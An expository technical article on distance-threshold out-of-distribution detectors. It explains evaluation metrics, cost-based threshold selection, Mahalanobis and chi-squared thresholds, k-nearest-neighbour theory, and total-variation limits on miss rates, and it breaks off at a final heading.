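# Distance thresholds in out-of-distribution detection: what can be proved and how thresholds are set

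## How a distance-threshold detector works and what could be guaranteed about it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs to a deployed model that are unlike its training data. A classifier trained only on photographs of animals will label a photograph of a car as some animal, because it has no other labels. A detector running alongside the classifier can flag the photograph so that a person reviews it or the system declines to answer. Statisticians call much the same problem outlier detection, and engineers who monitor machinery call it novelty detection. In all these fields, developers have plenty of normal examples and few or none of what the detector should catch. For example, a factory can record months of a machine running well, but it would have to damage the machine in every possible way to record every fault.

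A distance-threshold detector needs only normal examples. It measures how far a new input lies from the training data and flags the input when the distance exceeds a cutoff. This rule is simple enough that it may be possible to prove guarantees about its errors.

In-distribution data, or normal data, are inputs from the same distribution as the training set. An OOD input comes from some other distribution, which the detector's designers don't know in advance. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, proposes a stricter definition, under which a distribution is OOD only if practically all of its probability falls on combinations of input and label that practically never occur in normal data. But OOD inputs can lie close to normal ones even under this definition, because a detector receives the input without the label, and a photograph of an unfamiliar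 breed of dog can look almost exactly like one of a familiar breed.

### From input to decision

A distance-threshold detector usually has a feature map, a distance score and a threshold. The feature map is the part of a trained neural network that turns an input into a vector of numbers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022), the inputs are images, and each vector has 512 numbers in one experiment. The distance score is a single number that grows as the input becomes more unusual. Sun and colleagues use the distance from the input's vector to the k-th nearest of the stored training vectors, with k = 50 on one dataset. Other detectors use the distance to the average of a class, adjusted for how widely the data spread in each direction. The detector flags the input if its score is above the threshold and otherwise accepts it as normal.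 Sun and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the distance, so their detector flags scores below the threshold instead.

Suppose the feature map produces two numbers, and the detector has stored four normal vectors: (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2). It scores each input by the straight-line distance from the input's feature vector to the nearest stored vector, and its threshold is 1.5. The detector then receives three inputs.

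- One lands at (2, 2.5). The nearest stored vector is (2, 2), so the score is 0.5 and the detector accepts the input.
- One lands at (5, 6), which is 3 away from (2, 2) along one axis and 4 along the other. The score is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the detector flags it.
- One lands at (2.6, 2.8). The score is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and the detector accepts it, whether or not it is in fact normal.

A threshold of 1.5 is meaningful only for this particular score. If the detector used squared distances, a threshold of 2.25 would give the same decisions. Training a detector does not set its threshold, so someone has to choose one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that outlier detectors do not by themselves supply a cutoff that limits false positives. Sun and colleagues pick the value at which the detector accepts about 95% of normal data, which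 requires no OOD data.

### Two errors and one threshold

The false-alarm rate is the fraction of normal inputs that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the fraction of OOD inputs that it accepts, so neither depends on how common OOD inputs are.

Suppose someone runs the two-dimensional detector on twenty new normal inputs and five OOD inputs. Fifteen of the normal scores are 0.6 or less, and the other five are 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.8. The OOD scores are 0.7, 1.0, 1.6, 3.0 and 5.0.

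| Threshold | False alarms among 20 normal inputs | Misses among 5 OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 (0%) | 3 (60%) |
| 1.5 | 1 (5%) | 2 (40%) |
| 0.95 | 3 (15%) | 1 (20%) |
| 0.65 | 5 (25%) | 0 (0%) |

Lowering the threshold can only add false alarms and remove misses. Because the scores of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. Eliminating both would require a different score, which usually means a different feature map or distance.

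To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers often plot the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of normal inputs flagged as the threshold is lowered. This plot is the ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection), and the area under it is the AUROC. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent definition that is easy to compute. The AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a larger score than a random normal one, with ties counting one half. In the example, the OOD input has the larger score in 91 of the 20 × 5 = 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.91. A score that carried no information would get 0.5.

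The other common figure, FPR95, is measured at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of normal inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses at that threshold. In the example, the threshold at this usual setting is 1.5, and FPR95 is 40% despite the high AUROC of 0.91.

A perfect AUROC means only that at least one threshold separates the two test sets, as Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) observe in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. If the gap between the sets is narrow, a threshold slightly to one side of it produces many errors, and a builder without OOD data cannot see where the gap is.

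### A warning about "false positives"

In medicine and statistics, a positive is normally the thing one is looking for, so a false positive in OOD detection would be a false alarm. Much of the OOD literature instead calls normal data the positive class, so its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD inputs accepted as normal, or the miss rate. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) already defines FPR this way, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) still does.

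Papers differ in which class they treat as positive when they report FPR95. The first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), treats normal data as positive. A year later, Zhang and colleagues reversed this in version 1.5, so its FPR95 is a false-alarm rate, the share of normal inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, also uses the reversed definition. To catch at least 95% of five OOD inputs, the two-dimensional detector has to catch all five, which requires a threshold just under 0.7 and produces five false alarms among the twenty normal inputs. The same 25 scores therefore give an FPR95 of 25% under the reversed definition and 40% when normal data is treated as positive.

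Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found different metrics published under the same name. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) mixes two meanings on a single page, defining the figure as the proportion of OOD samples taken for normal and then explaining it as a tendency towards false alarms. Anyone comparing two results has to check which class each paper counts as positive.

### What the best threshold would be

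Accepting 95% of normal inputs is a habit of benchmarks. A user with something at stake would rather ask what each error costs. Let p be the share of OOD inputs among everything that arrives, F(t) the false-alarm rate at threshold t and M(t) the miss rate. The expected cost per input is

(1 − p) × cost of a false alarm × F(t) + p × cost of a miss × M(t),

and the best threshold is the t that makes this sum smallest. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, use this formula for classifiers in general. Two trivial detectors give a yardstick, as *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (2023) notes: flagging everything costs (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and flagging nothing costs p × the cost of a miss. A detector that cannot beat both is not worth running.

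The best threshold depends on p, the fraction of inputs that are OOD, even when the detector and its error rates at each threshold stay the same. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1. If one input in a thousand is OOD, the threshold in the table above with the lowest expected loss is 2.0, at 0.06 per input. At three in a thousand it is 1.5, and at one in a hundred it is 0.65, which gives no misses and 25% false alarms. This tenfold increase in p moves the best threshold from one end of the table to the other.

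The formula leaves out the classifier's own errors. The classifier can still get an accepted normal input wrong, and rejecting an input it would have got wrong does little harm. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) combines all of these losses in one model, with p as a parameter. At p = 0, the model reduces to the older theory of when a classifier should abstain.

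The builder of a detector can estimate F(t) from normal data but knows neither p nor M(t). Provost and Fawcett stress that class shares and costs are seldom known precisely and tend to change over time, as the amount of fraud does from month to month. The miss rate is even harder to know because it depends on which novel inputs turn up. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector that scores images by the classifier's confidence, with a single threshold set to accept 95% of normal images. It missed 4% of the OOD images from one dataset and 51% of those from another. Likewise, if all five OOD inputs in the two-dimensional example had landed near (2.6, 2.8), a threshold of 1.5 would have missed every one of them, with the false-alarm rate still at 5%.

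The same gap in knowledge affects the score. According to Paplhám and colleagues, who rely on a lemma that Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933, the best possible rule flags an input when its density under the OOD distribution, divided by its density under the normal distribution, exceeds a cutoff. With the cost formula above, the cutoff is [(1 − p) × cost of a false alarm] / [p × cost of a miss]. Distance from the training data can at most stand in for the denominator of the density ratio, since the normal density is presumably small far from the data. The normal data contain no information about the numerator. If OOD inputs spread evenly over the whole space, the numerator is constant and a good distance score ranks inputs as well as any score could, but it may not if OOD inputs cluster somewhere.

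### How many flags are right

People who handle the flags notice how often a flag is correct, which depends heavily on p, the fraction of inputs that are OOD. They don't see either error rate directly. Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and the detector flags 5% of normal inputs and 70% of OOD ones. Among 10,000 inputs, it flags 70 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 normal ones. So 70 of the 565 flags are correct, or about 12.4%.

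In general the share of correct flags is

p × (1 − M(t)) / [p × (1 − M(t)) + (1 − p) × F(t)].

When p is small, the false-alarm term makes up most of the denominator. Catching all 100 OOD inputs instead of 70 would raise the share of flags that are correct only to about one in six. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1%, with detection still at 70%, would raise it to about two in five.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) calculated what share of alarms would be genuine for software that watches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day, of which 20 belonged to an intrusion. With 70% detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, 58% of alarms would be genuine. With one false alarm per 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine even if the detector caught every intrusion, and Axelsson expected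 that people would then stop responding to alarms. His inputs were guesses about a small imaginary installation, but the arithmetic holds for any rare event. The problem doesn't show up in accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. Provost and Fawcett note that always answering "normal" is 99.9% accurate when normal cases outnumber the others 999 to 1.

### Three things one might prove

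A **bound on false alarms** guarantees that the detector flags a new normal input with probability at most some chosen level, such as 5%. Bates and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for any score, using a calibration set, which is normal data kept out of training and used only to set the threshold. The proof assumes that new normal inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set, but not that the detector is any good. A detector that ignored its input and flagged 5% of cases at random would satisfy the bound and miss 95% of OOD inputs.

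A **bound on misses** states that an OOD input gets past the detector with probability at most some level. The bound cannot cover every OOD distribution, because under some of them the feature map sends every input to exactly (2, 2), a stored normal vector. Those inputs score zero, so no positive threshold catches them. Any proof must first exclude such distributions by assumption, and whether real novel inputs satisfy that assumption is an empirical question that the proof does not answer.

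**Stability under small perturbations** can be certified for a single input. A certificate is a proof that the detector's decision on that input stays the same under every change up to a stated size, including changes that an adversary picks. In the two-dimensional example, shifting a feature vector changes its distance to the nearest stored vector by at most the size of the shift. The input at (5, 6) scores 5 against a threshold of 1.5, so the detector still flags it under any shift smaller than 3.5. But an adversary changes the image, and the feature map may magnify that change. The feature map's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance. If the constant is 10, the certificate covers only changes to the image smaller than 0.35. A certificate can also apply to a wrong decision. If the input at (2.6, 2.8) was OOD, the detector missed it, and the same calculation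 proves that the detector would still miss it under any shift of the feature vector smaller than 0.5.

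## Thresholds computed from a model of the normal data

If a builder knew the exact distribution of the distance score on normal inputs, they could calculate the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. A statistical model of the normal data provides such a distribution. The most common model is the Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, which also defines its own distance. Sun and colleagues instead estimated the density of normal data from nearest neighbours and derived a threshold formula from that estimate.

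### The Mahalanobis distance

Straight-line distance treats all directions alike, but feature vectors rarely spread equally in all directions. Suppose normal vectors have a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. A vector 2 units from the mean along the first axis is only one standard deviation out, which is ordinary, while a vector 2 units away along the second is four standard deviations out. The Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, corrects for this by measuring displacement relative to the spread of the data. The two vectors' squared Mahalanobis distances from the mean are 1 and 16.

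For a feature vector z, a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, the squared distance is

d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

We can also write d² as the sum of yᵢ²/λᵢ over the principal directions of the data, where yᵢ is the displacement of z from the mean along the i-th direction and λᵢ is the variance in that direction. If normal data hardly vary in a direction, its λᵢ is tiny, so even a small displacement along it adds a lot to the distance.

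Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this distance to neural classifiers. They compute the mean feature vector of each class from the training data. They subtract from each training vector the mean of its class and compute a single covariance matrix, shared by all classes, from the differences. A new input's score is its squared distance to the nearest class mean.

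### The chi-squared threshold

Suppose there is one class, its feature vectors are exactly Gaussian, and the builder knows μ and Σ. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) turns a normal input's feature vector into m independent Gaussian numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, where m is the number of features. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squares of these numbers, which by definition follows the chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. *On point estimation of the abnormality of a Mahalanobis index* describes how the same distribution is used in medicine to find the share of a population whose test results are more unusual than a particular patient's.

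The threshold is therefore the value that a chi-squared variable exceeds with the chosen probability. With two features, the probability that the squared distance exceeds t is exp(−t/2), and setting this to 0.05 gives a threshold of 5.99. With 512 features, the squared distance has mean 512 and variance 2 × 512 = 1,024, so its standard deviation is 32. A bell-curve approximation puts the 5% threshold at 512 + 1.645 × 32, or about 565, and the exact calculation gives about 566.

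Without squaring, the threshold distance is √566 ≈ 23.8, and a typical normal input lies √512 ≈ 22.6 from the mean. Almost all normal inputs lie in a thin shell around the mean, and the threshold is just outside it, so the calculation is sensitive to small errors in the model's variances. If the true variances are all slightly larger than the model's by the same factor, every squared distance grows by that factor, and the shell moves across the threshold.

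| True variances, relative to the model | False alarms at a threshold of 566 |
|---|---|
| 5% smaller | 0.6% |
| equal | 5% |
| 5% larger | 20% |
| 10% larger | 46% |

With two features, variances 10% larger than modelled would raise the false-alarm rate only from 5% to 6.6%. The threshold is fragile with 512 features because the errors in all 512 terms go in the same direction and add up.

### Several classes

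With several classes, the detector scores an input by its squared distance to the nearest class mean, and this score no longer follows a chi-squared distribution. A threshold of 566 still keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. For a normal input from class c, the squared distance to the mean of c exceeds 566 with probability 5%. The smallest squared distance is never larger than this one, so it exceeds 566 with probability at most 5%. This bound holds for every class and therefore for any mixture of classes. It doesn't depend on how common each class is or on whether the classifier identifies the class correctly.

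How far the false-alarm rate falls below 5% depends on how close the classes are. For example, two classes might have a single feature, with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the class at 0 were the only one, 5% of its inputs would be rejected for being more than 1.96 from its mean, half on each side. With the second class present, nearly all of those on the right are accepted because they are within 1.96 of its mean, so the false-alarm rate is about 2.5%. However, the accepted region is also larger, so more OOD inputs can fall inside it.

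### Means and covariances estimated from data

In practice, builders estimate μ and Σ from training data, and the chi-squared law then holds only approximately. With N training vectors from one class, the squared distance of a new normal input follows the law of

((N + 1)(N − 1)/N) × A/B,

where A and B are independent chi-squared variables with m and N − m degrees of freedom. This follows from a formula in *Focused median bias reduction* (2026) for the distance between two sample means, if the new input counts as a sample of size one. *New insights into the statistical properties of M-estimators* (2017) gives a similar law for complex-valued signals and notes that it approaches the chi-squared law as the sample grows.

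Convergence is slow when there are many features. The average of B is N − m, so the ratio is too large by a factor of roughly N/(N − m). With 512 features and 5,000 training vectors, nearly ten per feature, the threshold for 5% false alarms is about 634. Using 566 instead would flag about 54% of new normal inputs. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and all the images contribute to the shared covariance. The corrected threshold for this dataset is about 572, and using 566 would give about 7% false alarms.

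A threshold read off the training vectors' own distances is also too low for new inputs, because the mean and covariance were estimated from those vectors and fit them better than they fit new data. *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) shows that the training vectors' squared distances, multiplied by N/(N − 1)², exactly follow a beta distribution and so cannot exceed 1. In the example with 5,000 vectors, 95% of the training vectors' squared distances are below about 563, which is even lower than the chi-squared value. Accepting 95% of new inputs requires a threshold of 634.

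*Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data* describes a detector trained on 302 samples with 96 features each. The chi-squared quantile is only approximate in this setting, so the detector uses a quantile of the training distances as its threshold. If the data were Gaussian and the detector used the ordinary covariance estimate, the average squared distance would be about 96 for training samples and about 142 for new normal samples. The detector instead uses a shrinkage estimate, which pulls the covariance matrix towards a multiple of the identity matrix. This should narrow the gap, but no simple formula gives the size of the reduction.

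### Whether real features are Gaussian

More training data reduces estimation error but does not make the features Gaussian. Lee and colleagues argued for the Gaussian model from the form of the softmax, the last step of most neural classifiers. If the features of each class are Gaussian and all classes share a covariance matrix, the probability of each class given the features has the same mathematical form as the softmax. They concluded that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" such a distribution.

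The implication from Gaussian classes to softmax does not hold in reverse. Multiplying every class density by the same function of the features z preserves the classifier's softmax form, because that function cancels when the classes are compared. The features can therefore have almost any distribution. Lee and colleagues also reported that assigning each image to the nearest class mean, by Mahalanobis distance, was as accurate as the softmax classifier. That result concerns which class mean is nearest, whereas a false-alarm threshold depends on how many normal inputs lie far from all the class means.

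Sun and colleagues used the Henze-Zirkler test to check whether the feature vectors of each class could have come from a multivariate Gaussian distribution. The classes failed at the 5% significance level. With thousands of vectors per class, the test can detect departures from a Gaussian that are too small to matter for most purposes, so a failure does not by itself show how wrong the threshold is. But the table above shows that in 512 dimensions even small departures matter.

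Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, measured how far features depart from the Gaussian model. In a Gaussian model with many features, the lengths of the feature vectors within a class should be nearly constant, for the same reason that distances from the mean fall in a thin shell. In SwinV2-B, an image classifier with 1,024 features, the lengths varied much more than the fitted model predicted, both within and between classes. The features also had heavier tails than a Gaussian, meaning that extreme values were more common. One vision transformer they examined, trained with a recipe known as augreg, behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

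They then compared the spread of each class with the shared covariance by averaging the squared relative difference in variance over random directions. This average would be zero if all classes had the same covariance. It was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the augreg transformer. A value of 0.05 corresponds to a typical difference of about 22%, which is still large when setting a threshold. In a model with 512 features, a class whose variances were all 22% above the shared ones would have an average squared distance of about 625, and a threshold of 566 would flag about 94% of its normal inputs. Classes with smaller variances would produce almost no false alarms. Dividing each vector by its length reduced the value for SwinV2-B from 0.26 to 0.12.

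The better-fitting model also detected OOD images more reliably. At thresholds that accept 95% of normal images, the Mahalanobis score missed 31.3% of the OOD images in the NINCO test set with the augreg transformer's features and 58.2% with SwinV2-B's. The two models differ in other ways too, so the fit may not explain the whole difference.

A Mahalanobis detector can work well even when its model is wrong. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the assumption of a shared covariance unreasonable, because softmax classifiers tend to spread each class outwards from the origin in its own direction. To find out why the score still works, they split the 512 principal directions of a CIFAR-10 classifier into two groups. The nine directions with the largest variance were enough to classify images with 94.1% accuracy, as good as using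 all 512, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%.

When the OOD inputs were photographs of house numbers, the order was reversed. The nine main directions gave an AUROC of 0.881 and the other 503 gave 0.941, slightly above the 0.939 of the full score. The useful signal came from directions in which normal images hardly vary and OOD images vary more. A single Gaussian fitted without class labels did as well as the version with class means. A high AUROC is thus no evidence that the Gaussian model is right, since the AUROC depends only on how the score ranks inputs, whereas the chi-squared threshold depends on the score's actual values.

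The detector that Lee and colleagues recommend slightly alters each input to reduce its Mahalanobis distance, computes the distance at several layers of the network and sums the results with weights learned from validation samples. On CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as OOD inputs, these changes cut the share of OOD inputs missed from about 45% to under 4%, at thresholds that accept 95% of normal images. But the weighted sum does not follow a chi-squared distribution even if the features at every layer are Gaussian, so the builder has to find the threshold some other way.

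### A guarantee for mixtures of Gaussians

The chi-squared calculation covers only false alarms. Analyzing misses also requires a model of the OOD inputs. In *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, Morteza and Li (2021) assume that the normal data consist of k equally common Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix Σ, and that the OOD inputs come from another Gaussian with its own mean and the same Σ.

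Their score replaces the nearest class with a sum over all classes:

S(z) = exp(−d₁²/2) + … + exp(−dₖ²/2),

where dᵢ is the Mahalanobis distance from z to the mean of class i. Under the assumptions, S is proportional to the density of normal data at z. It is large for normal inputs, so −log S serves as a distance score, and a threshold on −log S flags exactly the inputs whose normal density is below some level. Morteza and Li call this the ideal detector. It is ideal in the sense of Neyman and Pearson only if OOD inputs spread evenly, which the Gaussian in their own theorem does not.

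In practice the sum makes little difference. The score −log S never exceeds half the smallest squared distance and falls below it by at most log k. For ten classes, log k is 2.3, while half the squared distance is typically around 256 with 512 features. In Morteza and Li's experiments, the new score missed 37.2% of OOD inputs on CIFAR-10, against 37.0% for the nearest-class score. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, both missed 57.0%.

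The main theorem has two parts. Let αᵢ be half the Mahalanobis distance between the mean of class i and the mean of the OOD inputs.

- The average of S over OOD inputs is at most the sum, over all classes, of P(an OOD input lies at least αᵢ from its own mean) + exp(−αᵢ²/2).
- The average of S over normal inputs exceeds its average over OOD inputs by at most α₁ + … + αₖ.

The first part follows from the triangle inequality. An OOD input within αᵢ of its own mean is at least αᵢ from the mean of class i, so its term in S is at most exp(−αᵢ²/2). For every other OOD input the term is at most 1. The second part uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the average of a bounded score can differ between two distributions that are close to each other. So OOD inputs that are far enough away have a small average S, and the averages for OOD and normal inputs converge as the distance shrinks. A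 corollary in the paper uses the full distance in the first bound where the theorem uses half, but this does not affect the conclusion about the limit.

These bounds concern averages, but a detector's user cares about the miss rate. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be much larger than its average, turns the first bound into a bound on the miss rate. The result is very weak in high dimensions. With 512 features, OOD inputs typically lie 22.6 from their own mean, so the first bound stays close to its trivial value of k until αᵢ exceeds about 22.6, that is, until the two means are about 45 apart. With one class and a threshold of 566, Markov's inequality guarantees 95% detection only once the means are about 82 apart.

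An exact calculation for this case gives a much better answer. If the means are δ apart, the squared distance of an OOD input averages 512 + δ². The detector catches about half of the OOD inputs at δ = 7.3 and 95% at δ = 11. This calculation also assumes that OOD inputs are Gaussian with the same covariance as the normal data. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that this is false for real features, where OOD inputs vary more than normal ones along most directions. This difference makes detection easier than the model predicts, but other OOD distributions could make it harder.

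In Morteza and Li's simulations, misses increased as the number of features grew from 100 to 1,000 with the distance between means fixed at 10. The one-class calculation shows why. The OOD inputs' average squared distance is higher by δ² = 100 regardless of dimension, but the random variation in squared distance grows with the square root of the dimension. The calculated miss rate is well under 1% with 100 features and about 31% with 1,000. Misses in the simulations also increased with the number of classes. The OOD mean is equally far from all class means and closer to them than they are to one another, so each added class gives an OOD input another class it could happen to resemble.

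### Fitting only the tail

A false-alarm threshold depends only on the largest normal distances, so a builder can model those and ignore the rest. Extreme value theory supports this by showing that, for a wide range of starting distributions, the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three families of distributions, much as averages approach the bell curve. One of the three is related to the Weibull distribution, which has a scale and a shape that the builder fits to the largest distances. OpenMax, which Morteza and Li list among the early OOD detectors, is based on this theory. The method is most useful for very low false-alarm rates. With 1,000 normal scores, a builder who wants one false alarm in 10,000 has no observed score to use as the threshold and has to extrapolate. But the theory describes a limit and does not specify how many of the largest distances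 to include in the fit, and this choice can change the extrapolated threshold considerably. Using distances from training data also has the flaw described above, because they are smaller than those of new normal inputs.

### The k-nearest-neighbour detector

Sun and colleagues do not assume any shape for the normal data. They first divide every feature vector by its length, so that all vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1. Their score is then the distance r from the new input's feature vector to the k-th nearest stored training vector.

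With k = 1, the detector accepts an input if it lies in any of the equal-sized balls centred on the stored vectors. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a few odd training images. Sun and colleagues used validation to choose k from a list of values between 1 and 5,000. They selected 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs.

The score is closely related to density. If the k-th neighbour is close, many training vectors are packed into a small area. A patch of the sphere with radius r has an area of about c × r^(m−1), where m is the number of features and c is a constant. The exponent is m − 1 because the surface of a sphere has one dimension fewer than the space around it. The patch contains k of the n stored vectors, so the estimated density of normal data there is

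k / (c × n × r^(m−1)).

### Theorem 6.1

The paper's Theorem 6.1 connects this density estimate to the best possible decision. It needs two assumptions about OOD inputs: they make up a fixed share ε of everything that arrives, and they have the same density everywhere outside the region where normal data are dense, and zero density inside it. With the sign reversed to match the rest of this discussion, the theorem states that the detector accepts exactly those inputs whose estimated probability of being normal is at least β, provided that the threshold is

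r* = [ (1 − β)(1 − ε) k / (β ε c n c₀) ]^(1/(m−1)).

The symbols have the following meanings.

- β is the probability of being normal that an input needs in order to be accepted. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best β is 100/101.
- ε is the share of OOD inputs, which the cost formula earlier called p.
- k is the rank of the neighbour, and n is the number of stored training vectors.
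- c is the constant in the area of a patch, and m is the number of features.
- c₀ is the density of OOD inputs in the region where they occur.

The proof applies Bayes' rule. The estimated probability that an input is normal is (1 − ε) × normal density, divided by (1 − ε) × normal density + ε × OOD density. Where the OOD density is c₀, this probability reaches β when the normal density is βεc₀ / ((1 − β)(1 − ε)). Substituting the nearest-neighbour estimate for the normal density and solving for r gives r*.

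Sun and colleagues set the boundary between the dense region of normal data and the region of OOD inputs at exactly the density just calculated, which they describe in their appendix as "chosen to satisfy the theorem". The equivalence then holds in both regions. Beyond r*, the OOD density is c₀, the probability of being normal is below β, and the detector flags the input. Within r*, the OOD density is zero, so the estimated probability of being normal is 1 and the detector accepts the input.

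The theorem is correct, but it depends mostly on the assumption that no OOD input falls in the region the detector accepts. This assumption makes the miss rate zero, but real OOD inputs do fall in that region. The theorem does justify the form of the rule, a cutoff on the k-th neighbour distance, for OOD inputs that are spread evenly over the region where normal data are scarce.

The theorem also concerns estimated densities, so the accuracy of the estimate matters. Sun and colleagues cite a result by Zhao and Lai in which the error shrinks faster than (k/n)^(1/(m−1)) + √(1/k) as the data grow. For k = 50, n = 50,000 and m = 512, the first term is 0.987. Reducing it to 0.5 with the same k would require more than 10¹⁵⁵ training vectors. The result guarantees that the estimate converges, but for vectors that fill all 512 dimensions it does not guarantee an accurate estimate at any realistic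 sample size.

### What the exponent does to the threshold

The formula for r* requires ε and c₀, and neither can be estimated from normal data. But the exponent 1/(m − 1) makes the threshold insensitive to them. For m = 512 the exponent is 1/511, so a tenfold change in the term under the root multiplies the threshold by 10^(1/511) ≈ 1.0045. A tenfold error in the OOD share therefore moves the threshold by about 0.45%.

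For example, we can evaluate the formula with 50,000 stored vectors, k = 50, β = 1/2, and the value of c₀ that follows from assuming that OOD inputs spread over practically the whole sphere.

| Share of OOD inputs | Threshold r* from the formula |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.994 |
| 10% | 0.999 |
| 1% | 1.003 |
| 0.1% | 1.008 |

The formula for the area of a patch is too inaccurate to show that the unknown share hardly matters or that a threshold of 1 is always about right. Because of the same exponent, an error of 0.45% in the distance corresponds to a tenfold error in density, so any approximation has to be more accurate than that. The formula treats the patch as flat, which is reasonable only when r is small. With the exact area of a patch on a sphere, the threshold for a 1% share is about 1.37 instead of 1.003, and the four thresholds in the table run from about 1.31 to 1.51. Two unrelated random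 directions in 512 dimensions are about 1.41 apart, so some of these thresholds would accept inputs that have nothing in common with the training data.

The exponent is also uncertain, because feature vectors of real images may lie close to a curved surface with far fewer than 511 dimensions. If that surface had 20 dimensions, the number of neighbours would grow like r²⁰, and a tenfold change in density would correspond to a 12% change in distance. The builder would also have to estimate this dimension, and then decide what it means for OOD inputs to be evenly spread, since they may not lie on the same surface.

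*OODD* (2025) extends the theory to a detector that also stores likely OOD inputs and compares new inputs with them. Its formula for the probability that an input is normal still contains the unknown share ε, and adds a second unknown, the share of stored inputs that really are OOD.

In their experiments, Sun and colleagues use their usual threshold instead of r*. It accepts about 95% of normal data and requires no value for ε, c₀ or the dimension. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) applies the same detector with a threshold taken from a reference dataset. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the k-th neighbour distance that 95% of the reference vectors do not exceed. This threshold is precise enough for high dimensions because it comes from the same distances that the detector will use.

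## What a guarantee of catching novel inputs requires

Morteza and Li's theorem and Theorem 6.1 of Sun and colleagues both concern misses, and both assume a particular kind of OOD distribution. A short inequality shows why any guarantee about misses needs some assumption of this sort, and a small body of learning theory published since 2022 establishes which assumptions are enough.

### A limit on every detector

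Let P be the distribution of normal inputs and Q the distribution of OOD inputs. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

A detector with false-alarm rate a misses at least a fraction 1 − a − TV of the OOD inputs. To prove this, let A be the set of inputs that the detector flags, so that P(A) = a. By the definition of TV, Q(A) is at most a + TV, so the miss rate, 1 − Q(A), is at least 1 − a − TV.

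If TV is 0.5, every detector with 5% false alarms misses at least 45% of OOD inputs. Keeping misses to 1% at the same false-alarm rate requires a TV of at least 0.94. More training data cannot lower these limits, because the proof covers every set A, however the builder chose it. A better feature map cannot lower them either, because a detector that uses only features still classifies inputs, and the TV between the two feature distributions is never larger than the TV between the input distributions.

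For example, in the Gaussian model from the previous section, if normal and OOD inputs have the same covariance and their means are δ apart in Mahalanobis distance, then TV = 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x.

| δ | TV | Misses at 5% false alarms: lower bound | Lowest achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 57% | 74% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 27% | 36% |
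| 3 | 0.87 | 8% | 9% |

The last column is for a detector that is given both distributions and measures displacement only along the line between their means. It catches 95% of OOD inputs once δ reaches 3.3. The chi-squared detector isn't given the direction in which the OOD inputs lie, and with 512 features it needs δ = 11 to catch 95% of them.

*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) applies the same idea to a detector's scores, using the TV between the distributions of a classifier's confidence on normal and OOD inputs. When the two kinds of input are equally common, the best possible share of correct decisions is (1 + TV)/2. Equivalently, the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate is at least (1 − TV)/2.

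A builder cannot calculate TV without knowing Q. *GradPCA* (2025) responds by changing the definition of OOD. It argues that the distribution of OOD inputs should not determine whether a given input counts as OOD, because that distribution has no effect on what the model predicts for the input. It proposes that an input is OOD if it lies outside the support of the distribution of normal inputs, which is roughly the region where normal inputs can occur. TV is then 1, so the bound imposes no limit. However, a Gaussian's support is the whole space, so under a Gaussian model no input would be OOD.

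### What it means to learn a detector

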